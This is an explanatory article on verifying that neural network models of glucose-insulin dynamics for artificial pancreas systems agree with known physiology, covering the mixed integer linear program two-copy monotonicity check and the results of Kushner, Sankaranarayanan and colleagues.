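# Sriram Sankaranarayanan on checking neural network models of physical systems against known science

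## Why an accurate model can still break known science

An artificial pancreas automates insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm sets the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. Many of these algorithms use a model to forecast the wearer's glucose, and researchers have increasingly proposed neural networks as the model. Insulin lowers blood glucose. If a network predicts, under some conditions, that extra insulin raises it, an algorithm that relies on the network could give insulin to someone whose glucose is already low. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, warn that this could cause coma or death.

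Sriram Sankaranarayanan, a computer scientist who has taught at the University of Colorado Boulder since 2009, works on automatic methods for reasoning about computer systems and the physical systems they control. He and several co-authors have studied whether data-driven models, which are fitted to recorded data rather than built from equations of physics or physiology, agree with established scientific facts.

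Sankaranarayanan and his colleagues use "conformance" to mean a model's agreement with known science. Engineers had long used the word for agreement between a product and its specification, or between a simple model and a more detailed one. To conform, a model that forecasts glucose must predict a lower level when insulin increases and everything else stays the same.

Accuracy is usually measured by the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared gap between each forecast and the glucose level that followed. RMSE uses only situations that occurred, whereas conformance compares forecasts for two different doses given the same history. If F(g, i) is the forecast from a glucose history g and an insulin dose i, the model must satisfy F(g, i′) ≤ F(g, i) for any larger dose i′. A patient takes only one dose at a given moment, so the recordings contain at most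 one side of each comparison. A network can therefore have a low RMSE and still break the inequality, as Kushner and colleagues found in 2020 with networks fitted to patient data.

*Verifying Conformance of Neural Network Models* (2019), an invited paper by Narasimhamurthy, Kushner, Souradeep Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, had already argued more generally that accurate, well-trained models often fail conformance. It drew on the insulin-glucose system and cars, and surveyed methods for verifying neural networks. In *Sherlock*, a description of their software tool, Dutta, Kushner and colleagues use "verify" to mean guaranteeing limits on a network's output for every input in a stated set. A test on held-out data covers only the inputs in the data. The 2019 paper opened a special session on the safety of autonomous systems. According to ICCAD's *Conference Program* (2019), the session's organisers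 had in mind accidents such as the Uber crash of March 2018.

In the project poster *Learning and Verifying Conformant Data-Driven Models for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sankaranarayanan, Heckman and colleagues give two rules for a vehicle model. Braking must never increase the speed, and a car on a flat road with neither throttle nor brake applied must never speed up. Drivers know both rules without needing data, but ordinary training does not enforce them. In *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) recount an experiment from the 2019 paper in which a network trained on real vehicle trajectories failed to predict that a car at rest with zero throttle would stay at rest. Their account is second-hand, although Dutta worked on both papers, and they do not report how far the predicted car moved.

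Sridhar and colleagues treat the stationary car case as a failure to generalise beyond the training data. The suspected cause in the glucose case is more troublesome because it is in the training data itself, which reflects how people with diabetes use insulin.

### Type 1 diabetes and one-sided control

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells of the pancreas that make insulin. Without insulin, most cells cannot take up glucose, so they starve while glucose builds up in the blood. Patients take manufactured insulin and try to keep their blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). High glucose damages the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart over years. Low glucose can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death much faster, which is why Kushner, Bequette and colleagues, in *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*, rank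 too much insulin as the greater danger.

A pump delivers insulin in two ways. Basal insulin is a small continuous supply, less than 0.1 units at a time, that offsets the glucose the liver releases between meals. A bolus is a single larger dose. People take meal boluses, typically more than one unit, before eating, and correction boluses, typically 0.1 to 2 units, to bring down a high glucose reading.

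Insulin from a pump acts slowly. It enters through the skin, takes 20 to 30 minutes to reach the bloodstream and peaks at about 75 minutes. Published figures for how long it keeps working range from about three hours to more than seven. A dose that looks right for a surge in glucose can therefore still be lowering glucose well after the surge has passed.

The pump also cannot reverse a mistake. A healthy pancreas makes glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose, but when Kushner and colleagues wrote in 2020, no pump outside research could deliver it because no shelf-stable form allowed variable doses. The pump can stop delivering insulin and let the liver release glucose. If that isn't enough, the wearer has to notice the problem and drink some juice. Kushner, Bequette and colleagues compare the task to cruise control in a car with no brakes and an accelerator pedal that responds late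 and then sticks.

Physiologists have written good equations for how insulin and glucose move through the body, but these are difficult to fit to one person. The best-known ordinary differential equation (ODE) model is the Dalla Man model, which US regulators accept in place of animal trials for the early testing of control algorithms. It has upwards of 40 parameters for each patient, some of which may change over time, and it includes quantities that nobody can measure directly without radioactive tracers. A typical patient has only a noisy record of glucose readings and a log of insulin doses, but a neural network can learn from these.

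### How a meal can make insulin look harmful

Kushner and colleagues describe how a network could learn the wrong effect of insulin from the log. People commonly take large boluses just before they eat. The food then raises their glucose, and the insulin does not visibly lower it until 60 to 120 minutes later. The network's inputs include the bolus but often not the meal, because meal records are hard to collect and unreliable. Training favors whatever pattern best predicts the next reading, and in the log, glucose rises after large doses of insulin. The trained network therefore predicts that insulin raises glucose.

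A linear model, much simpler than any of the networks, shows why better data of the same kind would not help. Suppose that over the forecast window each gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by a and each unit of insulin lowers it by b, so a meal of C grams with a bolus of I units changes glucose by aC − bI. Patients commonly choose the bolus in proportion to the meal, one unit for every r grams, so C = rI. A model given only the insulin dose will therefore learn a change of (ar − b)I. In the first hour, when much of the food has been absorbed but most of the insulin has yet to act, ar is larger than b, so the learned effect of insulin is positive. The model is accurate for every meal in the record, but it predicts a rise for a person who takes a unit without eating, when their glucose would fall by b. A longer record would only give a more precise estimate of ar − b.

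Correction boluses show the opposite pattern, since people take them without food and their glucose usually drops afterwards. A flexible network could fit both patterns by learning the right direction for insulin's effect at high readings, where corrections happen, and the wrong one at lower readings, which would be the worst combination for safety.

Kushner and colleagues suggest this as one common pattern that could produce the error, but they did not isolate it in an experiment. They also removed from their data any stretch with a meal between the inputs and the forecast. If meals explain the failures they later found, those meals must have been unlogged or eaten slightly earlier.

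### The 2018 controller

The group had a practical reason to worry about this, because it had already designed an artificial pancreas controller around such networks. Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan presented the controller at a computational biology conference in Brno, in *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems Using Neural Networks* (2018).

The design starts with a forecast of glucose 30 minutes ahead, based on the previous 180 minutes of glucose readings and insulin doses at five-minute intervals. Dutta and colleagues chose 30 minutes because a dose needs about that long to begin working. They had also tried shorter horizons. A network that forecast five minutes ahead was very accurate, but they judged it useless because it had learned to repeat the current reading. Its forecasts did not depend on insulin, and its error score did not show this.

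A single forecast gives no measure of its uncertainty, so they trained three small networks for each patient, each with two hidden layers of eight units. One predicts the mean. Another predicts an upper level that the true reading should exceed at most 5% of the time; its training penalises forecasts that are too low far more heavily than those that are too high. The third predicts a lower level that the true reading should fall below at most 20% of the time, because a network trained for 5% was very inaccurate. The lower bound is therefore the weaker of the two, although it guards against hypoglycaemia, the more urgent danger.

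The controller then searches for the insulin schedule that brings the mean forecast closest to a target of 140 mg/dL. The lower forecast must stay above 70 and the upper one below 210, and there are caps on each dose and on the total. Because the network uses simple on-or-off hidden units, the search is a mixed integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The pump delivers only the first dose, and the search starts again when a new reading arrives five minutes later. When no schedule satisfies every constraint, the controller drops the upper limit first, then the required range for the mean, and finally resorts to the patient's basal rate or no insulin.

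Dutta and colleagues trained networks on clinical and synthetic data. The clinical data came from a home trial of a pump that shuts off when it predicts low glucose, with 17 patients and 40 nights for each. They discarded the first three hours of every night, because an unknown meal and bolus might have come just before, and every night on which a patient needed sugar to treat low glucose. The synthetic data came from using the Dalla Man equations to simulate six virtual adults for 500 days each. The mean forecast error on the clinical data was about 7 mg/dL, comparable to the sensor's error, excluding two patients whose data the networks could not fit well.

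The controller was tested only on simulated patients. In the synthetic tests, the Dalla Man equations simulated the patient, including meals of up to 135 grams of carbohydrate that were not given to the controller as input. In the clinical tests, a second neural network trained on the same recordings simulated the patient.

| | Clinical data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for the patient | Second neural network | ODE model |
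| Patients | 15 | 6 |
| Simulated runs per patient | 100 | 180 |
| Length of each run | 7.5 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Runs per patient with high glucose (average) | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Runs per patient with low glucose (average) | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 68.9% | 92.95% |

The synthetic result is the stronger evidence, since the equations have insulin's effect built in and would have exposed a controller that pushed glucose the wrong way. In the clinical runs, a second network trained on the same data simulated the patient, which Dutta and colleagues concede may make the controller look better than it is. Even if both networks had learned that insulin raises glucose, the simulated patient would have responded just as the controller expected, and the run would have counted as a success. The controller did withhold insulin in every clinical run once glucose fell below 90 mg/dL,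 which is somewhat reassuring, but the paper reports no test of which way the forecast moves when insulin alone changes.

The paper also reports another fault, which was not apparent from the 7 mg/dL error. In roughly 33% of the clinical runs, the forecasts began to oscillate more and more widely, with predicted glucose repeatedly changing by more than 20 mg/dL in five minutes. The oscillations correlated with sudden jumps in the starting data, which probably came from sensor recalibrations. Of the histories with such a jump, 73% led to oscillation. Some runs without a jump also oscillated, but the synthetic models, whose data had no such jumps, never did. Every run stayed stable for at least 135 minutes, so Dutta and colleagues suggested feeding in fresh readings every 90 to 120 minutes and left the instability itself for later work.

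### Why an optimiser makes the error dangerous

A network that has learned the wrong effect of insulin may do little harm if it is used only for forecasting. People still take boluses with their meals and their glucose still rises afterwards, so the forecasts remain accurate. That pattern no longer holds when an optimiser chooses the doses. It evaluates doses in circumstances where no patient would have chosen them, and picks whichever gives the best forecast.

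In an invented example, the sensor reads 65 mg/dL, and the network forecasts 60 with no insulin but has wrongly learned that each unit of insulin raises glucose by 40. With a target of 140, the optimiser's best available schedule is two units, which would lower the patient's already low glucose. A lower limit of 70 gives no protection if the network used to enforce it learned the same slope from the same recordings, because the optimiser would then add insulin to satisfy the limit.

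Repeating the search every five minutes normally helps, since each new reading corrects for the gap between model and patient. With the direction reversed, each lower reading leads the controller to give more insulin. The delay makes this worse, because four to six decisions go by before the first dose reaches the bloodstream. Caps on the total dose limit the harm, but they don't correct the direction, and the pump has no glucagon to counteract the insulin.

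The National Science Foundation funded the group's work on this problem from October 2019 to June 2024. In the project's public summary, Sankaranarayanan set the goal of building models that people can safely use for "trustworthy predictions and control decisions", which requires more than good forecasts. He warned that, depending on how people collect the data and train the model, it can violate basic physical, chemical or physiological facts and threaten life and property. He proposed to expose such flaws through analysis.

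That was a statement of purpose. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used stronger language in a later poster with the same title, from about 2022, which called glucose models learned from clinical trials "dangerously flawed" and potentially deadly in an artificial pancreas. They were referring to representative networks that their own group had trained. The Medtronic 670G, the first commercial artificial pancreas that US regulators approved, runs on a conventional feedback algorithm.

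## How the check works: comparing two copies of one network

The rule F(g, i′) ≤ F(g, i) must hold for every glucose history and every pair of doses. There are infinitely many of both, so testing the network on examples cannot prove that the rule holds. Kushner and colleagues turned the rule into an optimisation problem that covers all the allowed inputs. For a given network, a standard solver either proves that extra insulin never raises the forecast or returns a case in which it does.

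### Small steps in place of slopes

The obvious test is to differentiate the forecast with respect to insulin and see whether the derivative is ever positive, but these networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are not differentiable everywhere. ReLU(a) equals a when a is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph has a corner at zero, where it has no derivative. The graph of a whole network has corners wherever one of its units switches on or off.

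The corners complicate the test but don't prevent it. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) point out in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* that the corners take up no volume in the space of inputs. Between them, the network is linear. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that finds the sign of the slope on each linear piece. Because the network is continuous, it is monotonic if the sign is the same on every piece, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units.

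*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) uses a solver to search directly for the worst slope. This works well with one hidden layer, where the slope is a sum with one term for each active unit. For deeper networks, the method checks each two-layer block separately. It can fail to certify a monotonic network, because some of the network's blocks may not be monotonic.

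Kushner and colleagues compare forecasts instead of slopes. They call a function F δ-monotonically decreasing in the input x_j, over a set D of allowed inputs, if

F(x₁, …, x_j + s, …, x_n) ≤ F(x₁, …, x_j, …, x_n)

for every input in D and every s from 0 to δ, provided that the raised input is also in D. In words, raising that one input by any amount up to δ never raises the output. The output may stay level. The definition does not require F to have a derivative or even to be continuous.

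A limit on the size of the step sounds like a weakness, but small steps chain together. To compare a dose of 0 with a dose of 5 units when δ is 0.1, divide the gap into fifty steps:

F(0) ≥ F(0.1) ≥ F(0.2) ≥ … ≥ F(5)

Each inequality follows from δ-monotonicity, and together they give F(0) ≥ F(5). The same argument works for any two doses in an unbroken interval, so δ-monotonicity there implies ordinary monotonicity. The choice of δ therefore affects how large a violation looks but not whether the network passes.

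The chain breaks if the allowed doses have a gap. Suppose D contained only doses from 0 to 0.1 and from 1 to 5 units. No step of 0.1 crosses from one range to the other, so a network could forecast higher glucose at 1 unit than at 0.1 and still be δ-monotonic.

### Two copies and one difference

One run of a network is enough to show that its forecast can exceed 400 mg/dL. Showing that it breaks monotonicity takes two runs, which is why computer scientists call monotonicity a "2-safety" property. The most direct way to check such a property, according to *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification (Extended Version)* (2025), is to join a program to a copy of itself and analyse the pair as one program. Kushner and colleagues do this with a neural network:

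1. Make an identical copy of the trained network.
2. Give both copies the same seven glucose readings and the same insulin doses at six of the seven insulin positions.
3. At the remaining position, give the original a dose i and the copy a dose i + ε, where ε can be anything from 0 to δ.
4. Subtract the original's forecast from the copy's, and call the difference z.
5. Find the largest z over all the allowed inputs.

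A positive z means that the forecast rose when insulin rose. If the largest z is not above zero, the network is δ-monotonic at that position for every input in the stated set. Because ε can be zero, z can also be zero, so a conforming network's largest z is exactly zero. If the largest z is positive, an exact solver also returns the glucose history and the two insulin records, differing in a single dose, that produce it. These inputs are a counterexample that anyone can confirm by running the network twice. The smallest z gives the largest fall in the forecast. Kushner and colleagues compute both extremes for each insulin position and call them its positive and negative sensitivity.

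Range estimation means computing bounds on a network's output over a set of inputs. The two copies and the subtraction form one larger network with output z, so existing range estimation tools can handle it. Many of these tools gain speed by computing an interval that contains every possible output but may be too wide. An upper bound of zero still proves the property, but a positive upper bound does not show whether the property holds.

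The two copies must share inputs to produce a useful bound. For example, the function F(g, i) = g − 10i conforms. With glucose between 40 and 400 and doses between 0 and 5, its forecasts range from −10 to 400. Estimating each copy's range separately and subtracting them would give an upper bound of 410 for z, because it would pair a glucose of 40 in one copy with 400 in the other.

Even with shared inputs, a loose bound can raise a false alarm. The function g − 10·ReLU(i − 0.2) + 5·ReLU(i − 0.3) also conforms, because it is flat up to 0.2 units and falls from there. A method that bounds each ReLU separately would find that a step of 0.1 units raises each one by between 0 and 0.1. It would then combine a rise of 0 in the first with a rise of 0.1 in the second, giving an upper bound of 0.5 mg/dL. No dose can produce that combination, since any step that raises the second ReLU raises the first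 by at least as much.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, reduce such false alarms by dividing the problem into cases and bounding each one more tightly. They track how much each unit's value differs between the two copies and define the cases by the sign of that difference. They run the network on each possible counterexample to check whether it is real.

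### Turning a ReLU into linear constraints

Kushner and colleagues avoid false alarms by writing the problem as a MILP, which describes the network exactly. The constraints must be linear and a ReLU is not, so each unit needs an extra variable v that must be either 0 or 1. Dutta and colleagues give the standard encoding in their 2018 controller paper. If a is the weighted sum entering the unit, y is its output and M is a large constant, the constraints are:

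- y ≥ a
- y ≤ a + M·v
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ M·(1 − v)

When v = 0, the unit is on. The top two constraints force y to equal a, which the third allows only if a is not negative. When v = 1, the unit is off. The bottom two constraints force y to be zero, which the first allows only if a is not positive. At a = 0, both values of v work and give the same output, so the corner, where the derivative is undefined, causes no problem here.

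The constant M must be large enough that the constraints allow every dose in the range. For the unit ReLU(i − 0.2) with doses from 0 to 5, the sum a runs from −0.2 to 4.8, so M = 4.8 is large enough. With M = 1, the last constraint would rule out any output above 1, which would exclude every dose above 1.2 units without warning. The solver might then "prove" a property that fails at 2 units. A needlessly large M is safe in principle but slows the solver. Dutta and colleagues suggest finding a tight value by computing the range of each unit's input in advance.

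The complete program contains these four constraints for every unit in both copies, the linear equations that connect the layers, the limits on the inputs and the instruction to maximise z. A network with 16 hidden units needs 32 on-or-off variables, which allow about 4.3 billion combinations. The solver avoids trying them all by fixing a few variables at a time and discarding whole groups of combinations whose upper bound on z is no higher than the best z found so far.

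No known method is fast on every network. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A counterexample is quick to confirm once found, but ruling out all counterexamples may take time that grows exponentially with the network's size.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a short construction that shows why it is hard to check whether a network's output can ever fall as an input rises. Any logical formula of a standard type can be turned into a ReLU network h that is positive somewhere if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and zero everywhere otherwise. The construction then adds an input t, between 0 and 1, and outputs ReLU(h − t). This output is always zero if h is, but wherever h is positive, it falls as t rises. A fast test for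 whether the output can ever fall would therefore tell us quickly whether a given formula can be satisfied, and nobody has found a fast way to do that for all such formulas.

Small networks are much less of a problem in practice. In single-core tests of the group's tool Sherlock, Dutta and colleagues bounded the output of a 100-unit network in 0.4 seconds. Size is only a rough guide to running time, since a network with 3,822 units took nearly six hours and one with 6,845 took less than four minutes.

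Sherlock saves time by adjusting a starting input to increase the output until it can find no further improvement, then using the MILP solver to look for any input whose output is higher by at least a set tolerance. Its answers are exact only to within that tolerance, which was 0.001 in the 2017 experiments. For a conforming glucose network, it would prove that no step raises the forecast by more than 0.001 mg/dL. Over fifty steps that adds up to at most 0.05 mg/dL, too little to matter to a patient.

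### The inputs that the proof covers

A proof holds only for the inputs that the constraints allow. Kushner and colleagues chose limits meant to include anything a patient's body and pump could plausibly produce.

| Quantity | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each glucose reading | 40 to 400 mg/dL | Range of the sensor |
| Change between readings 5 minutes apart | At most 25 mg/dL | Largest change that is clinically reasonable |
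| Insulin dose at the tested position | 0 to 5 units | Includes boluses, and stays within the range of the training data |
| Each of the other six doses | 0 to 0.1 units | Two boluses within 30 minutes are unusual |
| Increase in the tested dose (ε) | 0 to 0.1 units (δ = 0.1) | Similar in size to a basal dose |

The inputs to both copies must stay within the limits, so the raised dose also cannot exceed 5 units. With the other inputs fixed, the tested dose can take any value from 0 to 5 units. Because this range has no gaps, the chaining argument applies, and passing the check establishes ordinary monotonicity throughout it.

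The limits also allow some histories that are unlikely in a real patient, such as glucose readings that alternate between 150 and 175 every five minutes. A proof that covers these histories still holds for realistic ones, but a counterexample may describe a situation that no patient will ever be in.

### A worked example

Consider an invented network with one glucose input and one insulin input:

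F(g, i) = g − 10·ReLU(i) + 20·ReLU(i − 0.2)

Up to 0.2 units, only the first ReLU is on, and the forecast falls by 10 mg/dL per unit of insulin. Above 0.2 units the second ReLU adds a slope of 20, so the forecast rises by 10 mg/dL per unit. For a glucose reading of 150, the forecasts are:

| Insulin (units) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (mg/dL) | 150 | 149 | 148 | 149 | 150 | 156 |

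In the two-copy test, g is the same in both copies and cancels out of z. If both doses are at or below 0.2, then z = −10ε, which is never positive. If both are at or above 0.2, then z = 10ε, which reaches 1 mg/dL when ε = 0.1. If the step crosses 0.2, part of it lowers the forecast, so z is less than 10ε. The network therefore fails, with a largest z of 1 mg/dL. The solver could return a counterexample with a glucose of 150 and doses of 0.2 and 0.3 units, for which the forecasts are 148 and 149.

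Tests that used only doses below 0.1 units would miss this fault, because every comparison would show insulin lowering glucose at a steady 10 mg/dL per unit. Such tests are easy to run by accident, since most doses in a patient's record are basal doses in that range. Comparing each dose with no insulin would not be much better, because the forecast at 0.3 units is still below the forecast at zero. The fault would appear only above 0.4 units.

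### What a pass leaves open

The test changes one insulin position at a time and keeps the other six at basal levels. If a network passes at all seven positions, the result also covers raising several basal doses together, because raising them one at a time stays within the allowed set. It does not cover changing one dose when another position already holds a bolus. For example, if a patient took 4 units 15 minutes ago and the controller is deciding whether to add 0.1 now, the test of the current dose excludes this case because it limits the earlier dose to 0.1. A controller would face this decision after every bolus, while most of that insulin has yet to act.

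The check also tests only the direction of insulin's effect, not its size. A network that ignores insulin has z = 0 everywhere and passes. The five-minute forecaster from 2018, which had learned to repeat the current reading, would pass too. The model F(g, i) = g − i also passes, although it predicts that a unit of insulin lowers glucose by only 1 mg/dL. For a patient at 200 mg/dL with a target of 140, a controller using that model would calculate a dose of 60 units, and only its caps on insulin would prevent a massive overdose.

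## What the check found in three glucose networks

Kushner and colleagues trained three networks on records from people with type 1 diabetes and ran the check on each. For some inputs, two of them predicted that extra insulin would raise glucose. In the worst cases, an extra tenth of a unit of insulin raised the forecast by about 25 mg/dL. The third network could not produce such a prediction because its designers had restricted the signs of its weights, and its average error was no larger than that of the others.

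### The trial data

The records came from the observation period of a clinical trial in which Breton, Patek and colleagues tested software that advises people on their insulin doses (*Continuous Glucose Monitoring and Insulin Informed Advisory System with Automated Titration*, 2018). During that period, participants wore a glucose sensor at home for 38 days on average and logged their insulin and food. They logged about 211 meals and snacks each.

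It is unclear how many people took part in the trial. Kushner and colleagues give the number as 24 and then, in the same paragraph, as 29 adults and adolescents aged 11 to 57. The trial's own summary and Kushner's conference abstract on the same experiment, *Model Conformance in Blood Glucose Prediction Tasks*, both give 24. *Multi-Hour Blood Glucose Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*, a follow-up by Kushner, Breton and Sankaranarayanan, also gives 24, with the same average length of recording but ages from 21 to 62. Dropouts cannot explain the difference between 29 and 24, because the follow-up includes a 62-year-old and the oldest of the 29 was 57. The number is more likely to be 24. The uncertainty affects how widely the results might apply to patients, but not the check itself, which examines the trained networks.

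Kushner and colleagues extracted unbroken stretches of glucose and insulin values. They left out stretches with a recorded meal between the inputs and the forecast, since the networks could not have anticipated the resulting rise in glucose. They used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, with at least 180 minutes separating the two sets. Glucose readings taken close together are so alike that a purely random split would have made the test too easy.

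### Three designs

All three networks use seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses from the past 30 minutes to forecast glucose 60 minutes ahead. The inputs therefore omit a dose taken 45 minutes ago, even though its effect will peak during the forecast hour. The 2018 controller used 180 minutes of history for this reason.

M1 is an ordinary network with two hidden layers of eight units each, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Other researchers had proposed this kind of network for forecasting glucose.

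M2 splits its first hidden layer into units that receive only glucose readings and units that receive only insulin doses, and the second layer combines them. This layout came from the group's 2018 controller. Dutta and colleagues had based the layout on physiological equations. The two halves of the first layer represent the movement of glucose and insulin through the body, and the second layer represents insulin's action on glucose. Kushner and colleagues included M2 to test whether a layout modelled on physiology would improve conformance.

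M3 has the same layout as M2, with restrictions on its weights:

- Weights from the insulin doses to the first layer must be negative or zero.
- Weights into the second layer and the output must be positive or zero.
- Weights from the glucose readings to the first layer can have either sign.

These signs guarantee that the forecast never rises when insulin increases. Suppose one dose increases and everything else stays the same. Each insulin unit in the first layer multiplies that dose by a negative number or zero, so the sum entering the unit falls or stays the same. The unit's output does too, because a ReLU's output never rises when its input falls. The glucose units do not receive the dose, so their outputs do not change. The second layer multiplies all these outputs by positive numbers or zero, so its outputs cannot rise, and neither can the forecast.

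The proof holds for all inputs, so it covers cases the solver's check leaves out, such as a small extra dose shortly after a bolus. For M3, running the solver mainly confirms that the training program applied the restrictions correctly.

Training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the forecast error, and a step can give a weight the wrong sign. Kushner and colleagues "clip" such a weight, resetting it to zero. For example, if an insulin weight is −0.02 and the next step adds 0.05, the program sets the weight to 0 instead of 0.03. That connection then has no effect unless a later step makes the weight negative again. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same technique and the risk that hard limits on weights will lead to a poorer fit.

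### How accurate the networks were

In this experiment the limits cost almost nothing in accuracy. Kushner and colleagues compared all three networks with a forecast that glucose in an hour will be the same as now:

| Model | RMSE (mg/dL) | Forecasts within 20% of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| M1 (plain) | 46 | 63% |
| M2 (split first layer) | 47 | 62% |
| M3 (split, with restricted signs) | 46 | 61% |
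| No change | 56 | 58% |

They write that networks trained in the standard way break the insulin rule "despite having high prediction accuracy". The table does not support the word "high". M1's error is 18% lower than the no-change forecast's, but more than a third of its forecasts miss by over 20%. It gets only five more forecasts in every hundred within that margin than a method that uses no model.

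*MetaboNet* (2026) cites a recent consensus recommending that researchers compare glucose predictors with the no-change forecast, a standard baseline. This baseline also makes results from different patients easier to compare. In *MetaboNet-Bench* (2026), the best method's RMSE at 60 minutes was 33 mg/dL, against 41 for no change, a reduction of 20%. In one group of patients in *From Prediction to Practice* (2026), the best method's RMSE was 27.5, against 34.7 for no change, a reduction of 21%. Measured by percentage reduction, M1 and M3 are only slightly behind these much newer methods. Forecasting glucose an hour ahead is hard, and no method reduces the error by very much.

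The baseline error of 56 is unusually high. In *GlucoAgent* (2026), no-change errors at 60 minutes range from about 23 to 40 mg/dL across several datasets. The follow-up by Kushner and colleagues, which used data from the same trial, has a no-change error of 37. Neither paper explains the gap between 56 and 37. The no-change forecast requires no training, so the gap must come from which stretches of data the researchers tested or how they averaged the errors.

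In the follow-up, networks with restrictions like M3's reached an RMSE of 28 mg/dL. They used more information than M3, including 180 minutes of insulin history, the time of day and recent carbohydrate intake, and each was fitted to one person. Restricting the signs evidently does not prevent a more accurate forecast.

The argument about conformance does not depend on the models being highly accurate. M1 breaks the insulin rule and M3 cannot break it, but both have an RMSE of 46, so RMSE alone gives no reason to choose M3, the safer model.

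### Two forecasts that rise with insulin

M1 and M2 both failed the check. The most severe violation that Kushner and colleagues single out was in M2, where adding 0.1 units to the dose given 15 minutes before the time of the forecast could raise predicted glucose at a rate of 250 mg/dL per unit.

The layout from the 2018 controller therefore does not prevent this fault by itself. The networks in that controller were trained on data from different patients and forecast 30 minutes ahead, so they may not have had the same fault.

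The solver also returned specific counterexamples, two of which Kushner and colleagues print for M2. In each, the two insulin records differ only at 15 minutes before the forecast:

| Minutes | −30 | −25 | −20 | −15 | −10 | −5 | 0 | Forecast at +60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** glucose (mg/dL) | 176 | 151 | 176 | 151 | 127 | 102 | 77 | |
| Original insulin (units) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 287 |
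| Raised insulin (units) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 313 |
| **Case 2:** glucose (mg/dL) | 81 | 79 | 77 | 76 | 75 | 72 | 43 | |
| Original insulin (units) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 181.4 |
| Raised insulin (units) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 207.7 |

In case 1, the extra insulin raises the forecast by 26 mg/dL. (The doses appear to differ by 0.11 units, slightly more than the check allows, probably because of rounding.) The glucose history zigzags strangely and then plunges, changing by 24 or 25 mg/dL at every step, when the limit is 25. A solver searching for the largest violation will often end up at the limits. Kushner and colleagues acknowledge that such a glucose pattern seldom occurs in patients. They also consider it unrealistic for someone to receive no insulin with glucose near the top of the normal range.

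To answer this objection, they repeated the check on 10,800 recorded glucose traces of seven readings each, taken from the training and test data. For each trace, they fixed the glucose inputs at the recorded values and let the solver vary only the insulin. The worst violations over all the traces were almost the same as before.

Case 2 came from this second check. The person's glucose has just dropped to a dangerously low 43 mg/dL, and M2 predicts that an extra 0.1 units will leave it 26.3 mg/dL higher an hour later. This is much closer to the situation in which a reversed effect is dangerous.

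This is still only partly a real case, because the solver chose the insulin doses. The final drop, from 72 to 43 mg/dL, also exceeds the 25 mg/dL limit that the second check had removed. The drop may have been a sensor error, but a controller would also have to act on such errors.

Kushner and colleagues conclude that the violations "were not edge cases". Their results show that at least one recorded trace can produce a violation as large as the worst one in the first check. They report the largest violation over the 10,800 traces but not how many traces led to one, so the fault could be common or rare. They solved a separate problem for each trace, so they could have reported that number too.

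Raising the largest permitted bolus to 10 units, about twice the largest dose in the data, did not change the worst violations. In both printed cases, the fault appears at doses between about 0.1 and 0.3 units, just above the usual basal range.

### Why the failures depended on glucose

About 98% of the insulin values in the training data were basal doses below 0.1 units. The average glucose reading was 191 mg/dL, above the normal range, and the most common value was 400, the highest the sensor can report. Kushner and colleagues ran the check separately for low, normal and high glucose, leaving out readings above 300 because these are consistent with ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition. They also reduced the largest allowed change between readings from 25 to 15 mg/dL.

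| Glucose range tested (mg/dL) | Share of readings in the data | Violations in M1 and M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low (40–70) | 6% | Large |
| Normal (70–180) | 44% | Large |
| High (180–300) | 32% | Much smaller, but still present |

The lower limit on glucose changes had little effect on M1. In M2, it reduced the worst violation by about 15 mg/dL, to roughly 10 mg/dL for an extra 0.1 units. M2's most extreme results therefore depend on abrupt changes in glucose, and both printed cases contain a drop of more than 15 mg/dL. The remaining error is serious, at about 100 mg/dL per unit in the wrong direction.

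Kushner and colleagues suggest two reasons why the networks did better at high glucose. One is that the data contained more high readings, 48% of the total if those above 300 are included. This could help explain the poor results at low glucose, where there were few readings, but it doesn't explain why violations were much larger in the normal range, which had more readings than the high range they tested.

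They also suggest that the networks learned that insulin lowers glucose at high glucose levels because correction boluses are common there. This explanation fits the pattern better, since a bolus in the normal range is more likely to accompany a meal. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* gives the same explanation for why models associate insulin with rising glucose, and describes this as a frequent problem.

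The follow-up provides some indirect support. When Kushner and colleagues left carbohydrates out of the inputs, the RMSE was 31 mg/dL if the person had eaten in the past hour and 24 if not. Adding carbohydrates reduced the RMSE after recent meals to 27, so those meals affected glucose in ways that the other inputs did not capture. But those networks had restricted signs and could not have learned that insulin raises glucose, so the comparison does not show that meals would lead an unrestricted network to learn this.

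The 2020 data left out recorded meals in the forecast interval, so the meal explanation depends on meals that were either not logged or eaten slightly before the interval. Nobody has shown how common either kind was.

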